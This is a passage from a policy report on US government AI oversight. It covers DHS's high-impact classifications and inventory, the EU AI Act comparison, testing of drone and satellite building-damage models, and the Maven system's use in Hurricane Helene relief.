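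DHS could answer that an agent can look at the picture, see a cow and decide not to respond. If agents often do this, and also rely on patrols and other reports, the alert may be no more than a lead. But DHS's stated reason describes what the software does, while the definition depends on what agents do with its output. The department could look up how often agents respond without checking the image, and how often they go somewhere without an alert. Checking the image also can't correct a false negative, because nobody receives a picture of a person the tower missed.

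The memo's list of uses presumed to be high-impact also counts against DHS. It includes police use of AI to detect weapons, and a weapon detector, too, only alerts someone to an item it was trained to detect. A tool therefore cannot be excluded from the high-impact class just because its output is an alert.

The tower should count as high-impact unless DHS can show that agents decide where to go mainly on other grounds. The label does not ban a tool, but it would require DHS to find out, for instance, how often the tower misidentifies cattle as people and how many people it misses at night, which the department should want to know anyway.

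Froude's wider argument is less convincing. Froude holds that people cannot act independently of an AI output once they have seen it, so the output always becomes part of the basis for their actions. That may be true, but the word "principal" would have no purpose if any influence were enough. DHS also classifies some of its immigration enforcement tools as high-impact, including the face-matching app Mobile Fortify, although Froude writes that it has declined to classify them this way.

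### How DHS classified its tools

DHS published its 2025 inventory in January 2026. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*, the department classed 51 of its active uses as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It classed the other 46, many of them at CBP and ICE, as "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact". For most of the 46, including the address-finding tool ELITE, DHS gave the same reason it had given for the tower, that the AI only supports a decision and is not a principal basis for it.

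High-impact uses made up about 25 percent of the active total, but would have made up 47 percent if DHS had accepted the presumption in all 46 cases. DHS rebutted the presumption for at least 47 percent of the active uses to which it applied. This figure is a minimum because some of the 51 high-impact uses may not belong to a listed category, in which case the presumption did not apply to them.

DHS could have a high rate of exceptions without abusing the process, because the categories are broad and an agency with many search and translation tools will find some that matter little. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told FedScoop that the memo sets "a pretty high definitional bar". But when officials use one short argument to clear dozens of different tools, they probably did not look closely at how staff use each of them.

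FedScoop's three categories add up to 205, close to MeriTalk's count of 209 active projects. The small gap may come from entries whose status was unclear. Nextgov reported 238 uses, which probably include inactive tools. Totals for the year before differ in the same way. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* counted 158 active uses in the 2024 inventory, which also listed systems that DHS was developing or had shut down. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* gave 198 known uses for that year. The active counts, 158 in the 2024 inventory and about 205 in the next, are safer for comparisons over time.

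### What changed in the July 2026 update

DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026. EconoTimes dates the update to June 12, so the department probably finished the file in June and published it a month later. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* found that DHS had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards, three months after the April deadline.

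The delay does not prove that DHS was running tools illegally in the meantime. The memo required agencies to document their safeguards by April and be prepared to report them to OMB, which they could do without updating a public spreadsheet. But outsiders cannot tell whether an agency had a safeguard in April or added it in June, which is a serious gap in a rule that requires agencies to comply or stop using a tool.

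DHS also moved a few tools out of the high-impact class, including CBP's Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity. CBP gave no reason and erased the safeguard information it had previously published. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, called this perhaps the most troubling entry in the update. The entry also seems to conflict with the memo, which tells agencies to publish a summary of each such determination and its justification unless law or government-wide policy prevents it.

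DHS did explain its downgrade of the Consular Consolidated Database, which immigration officers use to screen visa applications and which includes facial recognition to detect fraud. The department described it as an advanced search function whose results are not a principal basis for any decision. Someone can at least check that claim. A search tool has little influence when it returns a file the officer already knows exists, but a match between an applicant's face and someone else's file may be the reason for a refusal.

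In contrast, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the part of DHS that screens airline passengers, reclassified one screening tool, Answer Engine, as high-impact. The tool went live on June 11. DHS described its safeguards but said an appeal process was "not applicable". This may be consistent with the memo, which requires appeals only when appropriate, but Bowman pointed out that the tool could lead to someone being held or kept from traveling.

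In the new inventory, ICE kept the class of its license plate system but changed its status to pilot. The system had been operational since September 2025, and the inventory gives no explanation for the change and no information on safeguards. The change matters because tracking private vehicles over time in public is on the memo's presumed high-impact list, and a pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it meets the conditions. An agency that relabels a working tool as a pilot should have to show how small the trial is and when it ends.

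Some entries became more informative. ICE disclosed the vendor, risks and safeguards of a real-time translation service it uses in immigration interviews. The entry also shows that ICE had been using the service since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed.

DHS retired four tools, including a high-impact Coast Guard tool for spotting people in distress in the water. It also retired ICE's Hurricane Score, which rated, from one to five, how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. TSA's AskTSA, which helped staff sort customer questions, no longer appears on the list, with no explanation. The public learns less from a missing entry than from one marked as retired, because readers of the new list cannot know that the tool existed.

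### Prohibitions that an official can waive

DHS has its own rules as well. Its Directive 139-08, from January 2025, lists uses of AI that the department's staff must avoid altogether. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, staff may not:

- rely on an AI output as the sole basis for an enforcement action or for denying government benefits;
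- make or support decisions through unlawful or improper consideration of traits such as race, religion, disability or predicted future behavior;
- improperly profile, target or discriminate against people on those grounds;
- conduct unlawful or improper large-scale surveillance;
- share data or AI outputs with outsiders who will use them in ways that break the law or government policy;
- use AI in any other way that breaks the law or government policy.

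Together, the directive and the memo set rules for an AI output according to how much a decision relies on it. The output may not be the sole basis for denying someone benefits. If it is a principal basis, the agency needs safeguards, and if it is a minor one, the agency needs nothing extra. Having an official sign each denial satisfies the rule against a sole basis. DHS then often cites human involvement as a reason the output is not a principal basis either. The official's signature can therefore help an agency avoid both the ban and the safeguards, even if the official rarely overrides the output.

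The words "unlawful or improper" also leave room for judgment. A ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, but extending it to improper surveillance could add a lot, depending on what someone in the department decides is improper.

A revised directive took effect in September 2026, and DHS released it the following month. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes it as mostly in line with the old one. The revised directive keeps the surveillance ban almost unchanged. That September, ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for work that would make it possible to monitor a million people and flag possible crime and fraud before it happens. ICE said it would assess any use of AI under the contract for consistency with the directive.

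The main change lets DHS's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," Bowman told Wilkinson. Bowman objected that the privacy and civil rights offices do not independently review waivers, that Congress and the public receive no notice of them, and that they never expire.

A waiver must be "consistent with law, regulation, and government-wide policy". Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center thinks a competent chief AI officer can always write a justification that explains away any conflict. The condition still protects some of the prohibitions, because no waiver can authorize unlawful discrimination or unlawful surveillance. M-25-21 is government-wide policy, so the chief AI officer cannot use the directive to avoid the memo's rules on high-impact AI. Dropping one of the seven practices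 would still require written reasons, yearly certification and a report to OMB.

The prohibitions that go further than the law are easier to waive. They include the ban on surveillance that is improper but legal, and perhaps the rule against using AI as the sole basis for enforcement. Waiving the enforcement rule would probably conflict with the memo's requirement for human oversight, but that requirement applies only if DHS classifies the use as high-impact. A prohibition should be hardest to lift when the person affected has the most to lose, but under the revised directive the difficulty depends largely on how DHS classifies the tool.

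The revision also weakened the role of the chief privacy officer, who previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections and now has to ensure that it "complies" with existing ones. Under the directive, DHS must also share its code and models across the government and publish code as open source. Publication could help outsiders examine the tools, but Bowman is concerned about reuse, since one office may take over a model that another office reviewed for a different purpose. M-25-21 partly addresses this by treating a significant change in a tool's purpose or context as a significant modification and requiring impact assessments to provide for reassessment after one.

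### How complete is the inventory?

An inventory can fail by leaving tools out or by revealing too little about the ones it lists. The best evidence of missing tools comes from records that advocacy groups obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, reports that ICE was operating roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23. DHS's inspector general also found 66 uses that the department had listed internally but left off the public inventory without formal justification.

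Such comparisons need care because an agency's records can include inactive systems. CBP's records contained about 75 systems, but only 62 were active, and its public page now lists roughly 60 active uses. Some of ICE's 42 tools may likewise have been inactive or not quite AI, although a gap of 19 is large for an agency of ICE's size. The figures are from 2024, so they show that the inventory was incomplete then and give a reason to doubt later versions, but they can't be used to determine how many tools are missing today.

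GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the AI inventories of 20 federal agencies and found that only five gave comprehensive information on every use. GAO told DHS to complete its inventory, but still found gaps in the 2023 list that DHS submitted in response. In a separate review in February 2024, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the tools it listed were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity uses on the list was not.

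By February 2026 the result was better. GAO found that the inventory DHS had published in January contained the required information, according to EconoTimes. This probably follows up the 2023 recommendation. It is progress, but GAO checked whether the information was there and did not establish whether the tools worked or how they affected people. Its review also came before DHS deleted some of that information in the July update.

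A complete inventory entry can still tell the public almost nothing about how well a tool works. ICE's entry for Mobile Fortify confirms that "sufficient monitoring protocols" exist, but gives neither their results nor an error rate. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's own minimal transparency standards. Even full compliance would not reveal how often the app identifies the wrong person, because the memo requires agencies to test their tools but not to publish the results.

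General-purpose assistants will make it harder to keep an inventory of AI uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development*, describes a planned ICE platform that would give staff secure access to large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An employee could use it to edit a memo and to summarize someone's immigration file. Only the second task might affect a person's rights, and an inventory that agencies need to update only once a year could easily omit it.

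Public disclosure also differs from telling the person concerned. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, the part of DHS that decides asylum applications, uses a text analysis tool to flag some applications for extra scrutiny. Mackler reports that applicants are not told about the flag, and that officers need special permission to raise AI findings in an interview. A flagged applicant has no chance to explain a harmless coincidence, even though researchers can find out that the tool exists.

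### Where the European Union draws the line

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, binds companies as well as public bodies. It excludes AI that serves exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, no matter who operates it. According to the Act's preamble, a military system is covered if it is used, even temporarily, for humanitarian, civilian or law enforcement purposes. A European army that lent its targeting platform to a flood response would therefore have to consider the Act, while Maven probably stays outside M-25-21 in the same situation.

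The Act also lists high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, prioritizing emergency dispatches, and many uses in policing and migration. The American surveillance tower closely fits one entry, which covers AI that detects, recognizes or identifies people in border control, except for checking travel documents.

A listed system can avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow preparatory task and does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. This test is harder to pass than the American one. An alert that sends a patrol somewhere materially influences where the patrol goes, even if the officers also had other reasons to go there. A listed system that profiles individuals is always high-risk.

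European rules are stricter in only some respects. Self-classification is a problem there too, because the supplier makes the first judgment about whether its own product qualifies for the exception. Suppliers must register a system even if they decide it is not high-risk, but entries for police, migration and border tools go into a part of the EU database that the public cannot see. The DHS inventory has faults, but it is public, so a journalist can notice when an entry changes.

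The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. Under the Act as adopted, most duties on the listed high-risk uses were to start on August 2, 2026, and public authorities had until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed uses to December 2027 at the latest. Agencies should check the amended text for the current date before they rely on the Act's protections or plan around its duties.

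## Testing automated damage assessment before responders rely on it

Memo M-25-21 requires realistic testing for high-impact AI. This is hard to do for software that grades building damage, because developers can test it only on past disasters, while responders will use it on new ones. Responders have good reason to want such software. Cioppa, Blua and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging*, write that human experts still make most rapid damage maps by looking at satellite images, which is slow, costly and hard to scale up when several disasters strike at once.

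### How a model grades a building

The images come from satellites, crewed aircraft or drones. One pixel covers about 30 centimeters of ground in a typical satellite image and about 3 centimeters in a drone image, according to *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025). A satellite can photograph a whole county but may take days to get into position. A drone usually flies the day after the disaster, often below the clouds, but covers only a neighborhood.

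*Challenges and Research Directions from the Operational Use of a Machine Learning...* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) describes a drone-based system from Texas A&M University that Florida used after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024. Mapping software stitches the drone's photographs into one image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. The operators then overlay existing building outlines, such as a public set from Microsoft. A neural network assigns a damage class to each pixel, and the software adds up the pixels inside each outline to give the building a single label, so a building without an outline gets no label.

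The system uses the Joint Damage Scale. "Minor damage" includes missing roof tiles, "major damage" includes a partly collapsed wall or roof, and "destroyed" means the building has completely collapsed, is under water or is gone. Other classes cover undamaged buildings and outlines that contain no building. Other systems divide damage differently. Some have a "possibly damaged" class, which Cioppa and colleagues point out is a statement of uncertainty and not a physical condition. An agency that compares the accuracy of two products should therefore check that both define their damage classes the same way.

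### Labels that nobody checked on the ground

A model learns these classes from labeled images of past disasters. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues identified 11 collections of such images, and in all of them people assigned the labels by looking at the images rather than by visiting the buildings. A model with a perfect test score would therefore repeat any mistakes those people made.

An audit compared damage labels for 15,814 buildings that appeared in both drone and satellite images after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. The drone images already had labels. For the satellite images, 83 annotators from two high schools applied the same scale, and a committee then reviewed every building and changed about 24 percent of the labels. The drone and satellite labels still disagreed for at least 29 percent of the buildings, even when the comparison used whichever satellite image best matched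 the drone label. The figure was 32 percent with the satellite image taken closest in time to the drone image. Labels from two satellite images of the same building disagreed only about 7 percent of the time, so most of the gap probably comes from the type of image.

The satellite labels usually showed less damage than the drone labels. The two sets gave similar totals for destroyed buildings, which is reassuring for search and rescue, but differed widely on minor and major damage. The drone labels may be more accurate because the images are sharper, but nobody can be sure without inspections. Water damage inside a house may not show from above.

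After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, agencies accepted drone images in place of ground inspections. People, not an AI, mislabeled the damage, and repairable houses were demolished as a result. The agencies then rejected virtual inspections for future disasters. A model that learns from similar labels could repeat these errors much faster.

### A drone system in two hurricanes

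*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) gives the fullest account of such a model in real use. The researchers know of no earlier system that graded building damage in drone images during an actual response. Their data came from ten US disasters and included 21,716 buildings labeled by 130 annotators. They trained eight models on 17,624 labels from six of the disasters and tested them on 4,092 buildings from the other four. The test was demanding because those four included a wildfire and a tornado outbreak, and the training data contained neither type of disaster.

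The best model had a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the five damage classes. For each class, F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's labels that are right and recall (R) is the share of the real cases that it finds, so F1 is high only when both are high. A score of 0.554 does not mean that the model graded 55 percent of the buildings correctly, and an emergency manager can't use it to work out how many destroyed buildings the model missed.

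In the field, the model graded 222 buildings after Debby and 193 after Helene, all in rural residential areas. This took about 18 minutes of computing, less than three seconds per building. Members of the research team ran the model remotely and inspected every output before it went to emergency managers.

That inspection led the researchers to judge the labels for Dekle Beach, in Taylor County, invalid and withhold them. The field crew had shrunk the image to send it over a weak connection, and each pixel covered about 25 centimeters. When the researchers later ran the model on the full-size image, 82.6 percent of the labels changed. The total of 415 buildings includes Taylor County, so it probably counts some whose labels no emergency manager received.

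Building outlines that did not line up with the image caused more trouble. At Dekle Beach, the researchers made 13 corrections by hand to fix 46 outlines, and the model labeled 39.1 percent of the buildings differently depending on whether the outlines were aligned. The companion field report by Manzini and colleagues measured only how often the labels disagreed, and nobody checked which were right, but the deployment paper describes the result as a performance loss of at least 39.1 percent. On the test data, which had reference labels, misalignment lowered the score only from 0.554 to 0.524.

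The longest delay was in moving the images, which took about a day to get from the field to the researchers. In one case someone carried them to the emergency managers by hand. Computing speed mattered little by comparison, though a computer in the field might deliver the results a day sooner. Many recipients also could not use the map files. After Debby the team added spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, because the one mapping specialist in the operations center had quickly become overloaded.

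The researchers later trained 91 disaster workers from 57 agencies, who asked only one question about how the model had performed in tests. They mostly wanted to know whether its output would fit into their existing work. An agency therefore cannot expect its users to ask about error rates and should assign someone to do so. Manzini, Perali and Murphy also concede that their manual oversight is not sustainable for wider use. The deployment is good evidence that the system can run during a disaster and that experts can stop a bad batch of labels, but it provides no accuracy figure for either hurricane and doesn't show whether the system improved anyone's decisions.

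### Why the next disaster is unfamiliar

*Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which a new disaster differs from the training data: the proportion of damaged buildings and the appearance of the damage. A fire may leave only foundations, while a hurricane may strip off the roof but leave the house standing.

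Many tests don't show how well a model will assess damage from a new disaster. *Beyond Static Semantics* (2026) notes that xView2, a standard test for satellite images, includes the same disasters in its training and test data. A model can therefore do well partly by learning what one particular hurricane looked like.

The BRIGHT Challenge, a 2026 competition, tested how well automated damage assessment works on unfamiliar disasters. Teams had to outline each building and grade it as intact, damaged or destroyed, using an ordinary satellite image from before the disaster and a radar image from after it. *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1. On new images of disasters that were in the training data, the best team scored 0.513. The final round used two 2025 disasters that were not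 in the training data, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The same team scored 0.069 in that round, and the winner scored only 0.182. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.35, so an agency that had bought the best tool for familiar disasters would probably have had a poor one for new disasters.

The fire had destroyed 4,729 of the 7,321 buildings in the test images, while most of the buildings in Jamaica were damaged but standing. The winning team identified the type of disaster, adjusted its thresholds accordingly, and trained its model further on the model's own most confident labels for the new images. These changes, along with combining several models, raised the team's score from 0.110 to 0.182. Chen and colleagues consider such adjustments legitimate in real operations, but warn that a model trained on its own labels can reinforce its own errors. The adjustments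 also make the model different from the one the agency tested, so someone should check a sample of labels again afterwards.

Two disasters are too few to show how large the drop usually is, and the sensors and seasons differed. Radar images are also harder to grade than photographs. But the organizers supplied images that were already aligned, and responders would have to align their own under time pressure. The problem may shrink as models improve. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) reports gains of up to 27 percent over an earlier model on unseen disasters.

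Some places are likely to get worse results than others. New or informal housing may be missing from the building outlines, and flooded homes with intact roofs may look undamaged. A model trained on American suburbs may do badly in a dense settlement elsewhere. Emergency managers also decide where drones fly partly by using hazard models such as flood maps, so a neighborhood outside the mapped flood zone may not be photographed early.

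### FEMA's remote assessments

FEMA's geospatial damage assessments work on a much larger scale, combining aerial and satellite images with machine learning and data on wind speed, the storm's path and buildings. According to FEMA's *Geospatial Damage Assessment Outputs*, the aim is to understand the full extent of a disaster within 72 hours. Officials quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *How Geospatial Imaging and IT Inform FEMA's Disaster Response* say that aerial imagery helps them decide where to send search and rescue teams and open registration centers for survivors.

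After Hurricane Ian in 2022, FEMA teams used AI, crowdsourcing and images to make 56,000 remote assessments and identified 24,000 homes with visible damage. According to FEMA's *Hurricane Ian* (2023), another 5,627 map-based inspections led to $78.3 million in aid without anyone visiting the homes. FEMA gives no error rates with these figures, which measure only the amount of work and aid.

*Geospatial Damage Assessments (GDA) model*, an entry in an OECD catalogue whose contents the OECD does not vet, states that the tool cut the number of structures needing human review after Hurricane Ian from over one million to 77,000. That left more than 920,000 structures that no person was due to examine. Most were probably fine, but a damaged house among them could go unnoticed until its owner complained.

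FEMA could cheaply estimate how many damaged structures the tool missed by having people examine a random sample of 1,000 that it excluded. If ten were damaged, the tool would have missed roughly 9,000 in all.

### The National Guard's promises and tests

The National Guard's two imaging projects have less public evidence behind them. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported in April that Project Bellwether compares angled photographs from aircraft with satellite images and maps. A Pentagon program manager said the Guard would deploy it in time for that summer's wildfires. The Defense Innovation Unit (2024), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, announced that Bellwether was going into production. In March 2025, National Guard Magazine still described the project's rapid matching as a future capability.

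The Guard tested Bellwether before these announcements, but none of the three accounts includes the results. A useful test would run it on old aerial photographs whose locations are known, including some of towns flattened by tornadoes. The Guard could then publish how often the software chose the wrong place and how often it found no match. A wrong match is more serious than no match, because an analyst who gets no match knows to keep looking.

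In the May 2024 exercise, Project Theia passed a test of one function, the delivery of live video. A month earlier, DVIDS had reported that officials expected the system to be fully operational by the end of the year, and by March 2025 the Guard's magazine called it ready. An officer described its map overlays as "highly accurate" but gave no figure. The Guard's chief data officer expects future tools to forecast landslides and floods after a disaster, and those forecasts would need separate tests.

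### Who bears the risk of a threshold

Even with a well-tested model, the agency has to choose how readily the model should flag a building as destroyed. Suppose a storm hits a town of 1,000 buildings and destroys 100. The model can run at a cautious setting, which detects 80 percent of the destroyed buildings and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, or at a sensitive one, which detects 95 percent and wrongly flags 15 percent.

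| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed buildings found | 80 | 95 |
| Destroyed buildings missed | 20 | 5 |
| Other buildings wrongly flagged | 45 | 135 |
| Total flags | 125 | 230 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 36% | 59% |

The sensitive setting finds 15 more destroyed buildings but also raises 90 more false alarms, or six for each additional building found. It is the better choice if missing a destroyed building is more than six times as bad as a wasted visit. Almost everyone would agree that a miss is that much worse when people may be trapped.

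But this assumes that there are enough crews. If they can make only 160 visits before dark, they can check all 125 flags from the cautious setting and reach 80 destroyed buildings. With the sensitive setting, they would get to 160 of the 230 flags, and if they went in no particular order, they would reach only about 66 destroyed buildings. The agency can avoid this loss by giving crews a map that shows the model's confidence score for each flag instead of only coloring buildings red or green. If crews started with the highest scores, they would reach about 85.

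A false negative harms the people inside the missed building. A false positive wastes the crew's time and harms whoever is waiting for that crew elsewhere. If a county used the same map to choose houses for demolition, the owner of a wrongly flagged house would be harmed most, so the county should aim for very few false positives and visit every house. An emergency manager who answers to the public should therefore set the threshold separately for each use and record the reason. Using the supplier's default threshold also decides whose risk counts, but nobody has to defend that decision.

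An overall detection rate can also hide who is most likely to be missed. Suppose that 20 of the 100 destroyed buildings are mobile homes, and that the cautious setting finds 72 of the 80 other buildings but only 8 of the mobile homes. Its detection rate is still 80 percent, but 12 of the 20 buildings it misses are mobile homes. Sending a crew to the mobile home park may help more than changing the threshold for the whole town.

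The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how many buildings the storm destroyed. In a town where 10 of 1,000 buildings are destroyed, the cautious setting would find 8 and wrongly flag about 50, so 86 percent of its flags would be wrong. In a town where half the buildings are destroyed, about 6 percent of its flags would be wrong. Crews who learned to trust the map in the second town would be badly misled in the first.

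### A trial beside human assessors

Before relying on a model, an agency should test it alongside its own assessors, either during a real response or on images from a recent local disaster. The assessors should record their grades before seeing the model's, so that its grades don't influence theirs. During a live response, someone should then compare the two sets of grades immediately and send a crew to any building that only the model flagged as destroyed. Withholding the model's output until the end would make the test slightly more rigorous, but it could delay a rescue.

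The model and the assessors may make the same mistake from the same image, so agreement between them is not enough to show that the model is accurate. Inspectors should visit a random sample of buildings, including some that both the model and the assessors graded as intact. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues caution that the scales for aerial images and ground inspections have no defined relationship, so the agency needs to agree beforehand on a question that can be answered from both, such as whether the building has collapsed.

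The trial should measure:

- misses and false alarms for each damage class, for both the model and the human assessors;
- the same errors by neighborhood and type of building, with extra inspections where there are few buildings of a type;
- the number of buildings that got no usable label, because an outline was missing or the image was too poor;
- the time from the flight to the moment a responder can use the result, including transfer and manual corrections;
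- whether assessors who see the model's label make better decisions than those who see only the image.

The number of destroyed buildings in the sample matters more than the total number of buildings. If a trial contains only 20 destroyed buildings and the model finds them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5 percent, the model would have to find every destroyed building in a sample of about 60. A county with few disasters may need to pool its results with those of other counties.

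The agency should set the passing standard before it sees the results, and base it on its own assessors' record. A model that misses 15 percent of destroyed buildings may be worth using if tired assessors miss 25 percent, or if it delivers a map a day earlier. Approval should cover only the kinds of disaster, image and building in the trial. In the first hours of an unfamiliar disaster, assessors should again check a random sample of the model's labels, and the person in charge should be able to withdraw the map if too many are wrong.

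## Moving a battlefield data system into disaster relief

A damage model does one job, and inspectors can check its results against real buildings. The Maven Smart System is harder to judge because it merges many sources of data into one display, and any of them can introduce an error. An agency that borrows it for a flood has to ask whose data go in, who sees the result and who acts on it. The US Army first tried using Maven for disaster relief after Hurricane Helene in 2024. Since then, the Alaska National Guard has used it after a typhoon, and the Pentagon has ordered the entire military to adopt it.

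### A targeting tool with many users

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 and first used it to find possible targets in satellite images and location data. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, based in North Carolina, was a leading tester of the system. National Guard Magazine cites published reports that US forces then used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen, and that it helped relay intelligence to Ukraine. In May 2024 the Pentagon announced a $480 million contract with Palantir to extend the system to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations. One of them, Northern Command, oversees federal military help in disasters at home.

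Responsibility for the system has shifted within the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that from 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite imagery, produced the image-recognition models, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office paid for the licenses and managed the text functions. A March 2026 memo gave the digital and AI office sole oversight. This should help responders, who need to know which office can fix an error they find on the map.

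Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran. It also reports that a strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts citing US officials blame the school strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

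### The request after Hurricane Helene

Hurricane Helene hit Florida on September 26, 2024. Two days later, flooding and other damage had blocked hundreds of roads in western North Carolina, according to the U.S. Army's *With bird’s-eye view, Army engineer researchers, Soldiers respond to Hurricane Helene*. FEMA and the North Carolina National Guard asked for military help, and soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps began moving on October 3, according to the U.S. Army's *Elements of XVIII Airborne Corps and Fort Liberty support Hurricane Helene relief* (2024). About 1,000 of them joined the response.

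It is unclear whether anyone requested Maven. The support package described in the U.S. Army's *US Army North begins support efforts to North Carolina* (2024) consists of helicopters and engineering equipment to clear roads. The corps may have brought the software it already used. If so, the officials who approved the request probably never considered Maven separately.

On October 7, defense officials told reporters on condition of anonymity that they used public data in the system as far as possible and kept out anything specific to the battlefield, according to DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response*. They also included FEMA survey data and sensor readings. They used some unnamed military capabilities to get information out of places with almost no working communications.

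Military Times' *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (2024) reports that Maven also tracked Guard members and active-duty troops in the worst-hit areas, and that 7,600 troops from 18 states had deployed by then. The military had used similar technology to monitor disease during the Covid-19 pandemic and to track individuals during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. So the technology can follow people as well as trucks, and although the officials preferred public data, another commander could choose differently.

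### What the map showed and who acted on it

The display showed road closures, cell phone outages, supply needs, troop movements and areas that nobody had served yet on one map. Officials contrasted this with an aerial photograph, which shows a place at one moment. With movement and time added, a planner might see that a road in last night's photograph is closed this morning.

The outage data may have been the most useful part, because people without phone service cannot call to ask for water. When planners can see that a town has an outage and has sent no requests, they have a reason to send someone to look.

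Officials said the map informed decisions about where to send medical supplies, how many truckloads of water an area needed and where to move food that was already in the region. Staff no longer had to type shipments into several spreadsheets, so they could spend the time analyzing the data and adding context before passing it to decision-makers. FEMA controlled its own supplies. The troops supported North Carolina's dual status commander, an officer who leads state and federal forces through separate chains of command.

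On this description, Maven was decision support. But an official told Military Times that the system pulls out the most important data for leaders, so it filtered what they saw. Much of the rest, such as merging feeds and drawing maps, needs little AI, so the most likely errors were ordinary ones, such as a closure that nobody had entered or a delivery recorded in the wrong town.

The officials declined to give any measures of success. They told DefenseScoop that the value lay in building lasting connections with other agencies, and that concrete measures would come with practice. Some measures would have been easy to collect even then. Dispatchers could have timed the gap between a town's first sign of need and its first delivery, or counted the trucks stopped by closed roads. They could also have phoned a sample of the towns that the map showed as served. If 6 of 30 had received nothing,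 that would have suggested that about a fifth of the towns marked as safe to skip still needed deliveries.

Without such figures, the evidence consists of participants' recollections. Colonel Sean Shields, who led the 20th Engineer Brigade in the response, later said on a U.S. Army War College podcast that Maven was the tool that let the responders collaborate quickly. According to the podcast's summary, this was Maven's first use on an unclassified network, and the system gave everyone involved a common operating picture. Shields knows what his brigade could see, but he is less well placed to know what a county official could see, or whether supplies would have arrived later without the system.

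### North Carolina's own map

The claim of a single picture also needs qualifying, because the North Carolina National Guard had built another one. *Defense Support for Civil Authorities and the Targeting Working Group* (Scott, Overbey and colleagues, 2025) describes how a small cell of Guard specialists kept a table in Excel and a map in ArcGIS, a commercial mapping program. They put the map on the state emergency agency's server so that civilian agencies could use it. The paper does not mention Maven.

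The cell took its method, but not its software, from artillery targeting, which has four steps: decide, detect, deliver and assess. The specialists decided which isolated communities had priority, confirmed their needs using aircraft, ground teams and public information, passed the case to units that had supplies, and assessed whether the help had worked. They rated each county red, amber, green or black for basic services such as water and medical care, using percentages where they had data. The state had been rating the disaster area as a whole. The county ratings helped commanders decide where to send troops and when federal troops could leave.

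The Maven briefing lacked the fourth step, although Scott and colleagues don't publish the results of their assessments either. They admit that commanders didn't set up the cell until four days after the storm, and that it then took a week to produce valuable analysis. They recommend mobilizing such a team before a storm arrives.

An award citation, the North Carolina Office of State Human Resources' *Efficiency and Innovation*, credits three Guard officers with a dashboard that combined 18 reports and tools. It says the dashboard informed more than 90 percent of the data shared by news agencies, emergency services and government leaders, but gives no basis for the figure. It also says the National Guard Bureau was considering the dashboard as a national standard for Guard members on state duty.

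Because two maps were in use during the Helene response, nobody can attribute an improvement in the response to Maven alone. The second map also shows that a state with the right specialists can build a working picture of a disaster using ordinary office software, if it can wait a week.

### Alaska, in an exercise and then a typhoon

The Alaska National Guard received Maven a few months before its 2025 Vigilant Guard exercise, which simulated floods along the Yukon and Kuskokwim rivers. Wolf Russo, who manages the Guard's common operating picture, loaded public data on roads, earthquakes and communities at risk. LaCount (2025) reports in *AKNG COP manager leads charge on AI integration in disaster response* that newcomers needed up to two hours of instruction. Staff used the system to track standard requests for help and match them with federal troops or Guard members under state command.

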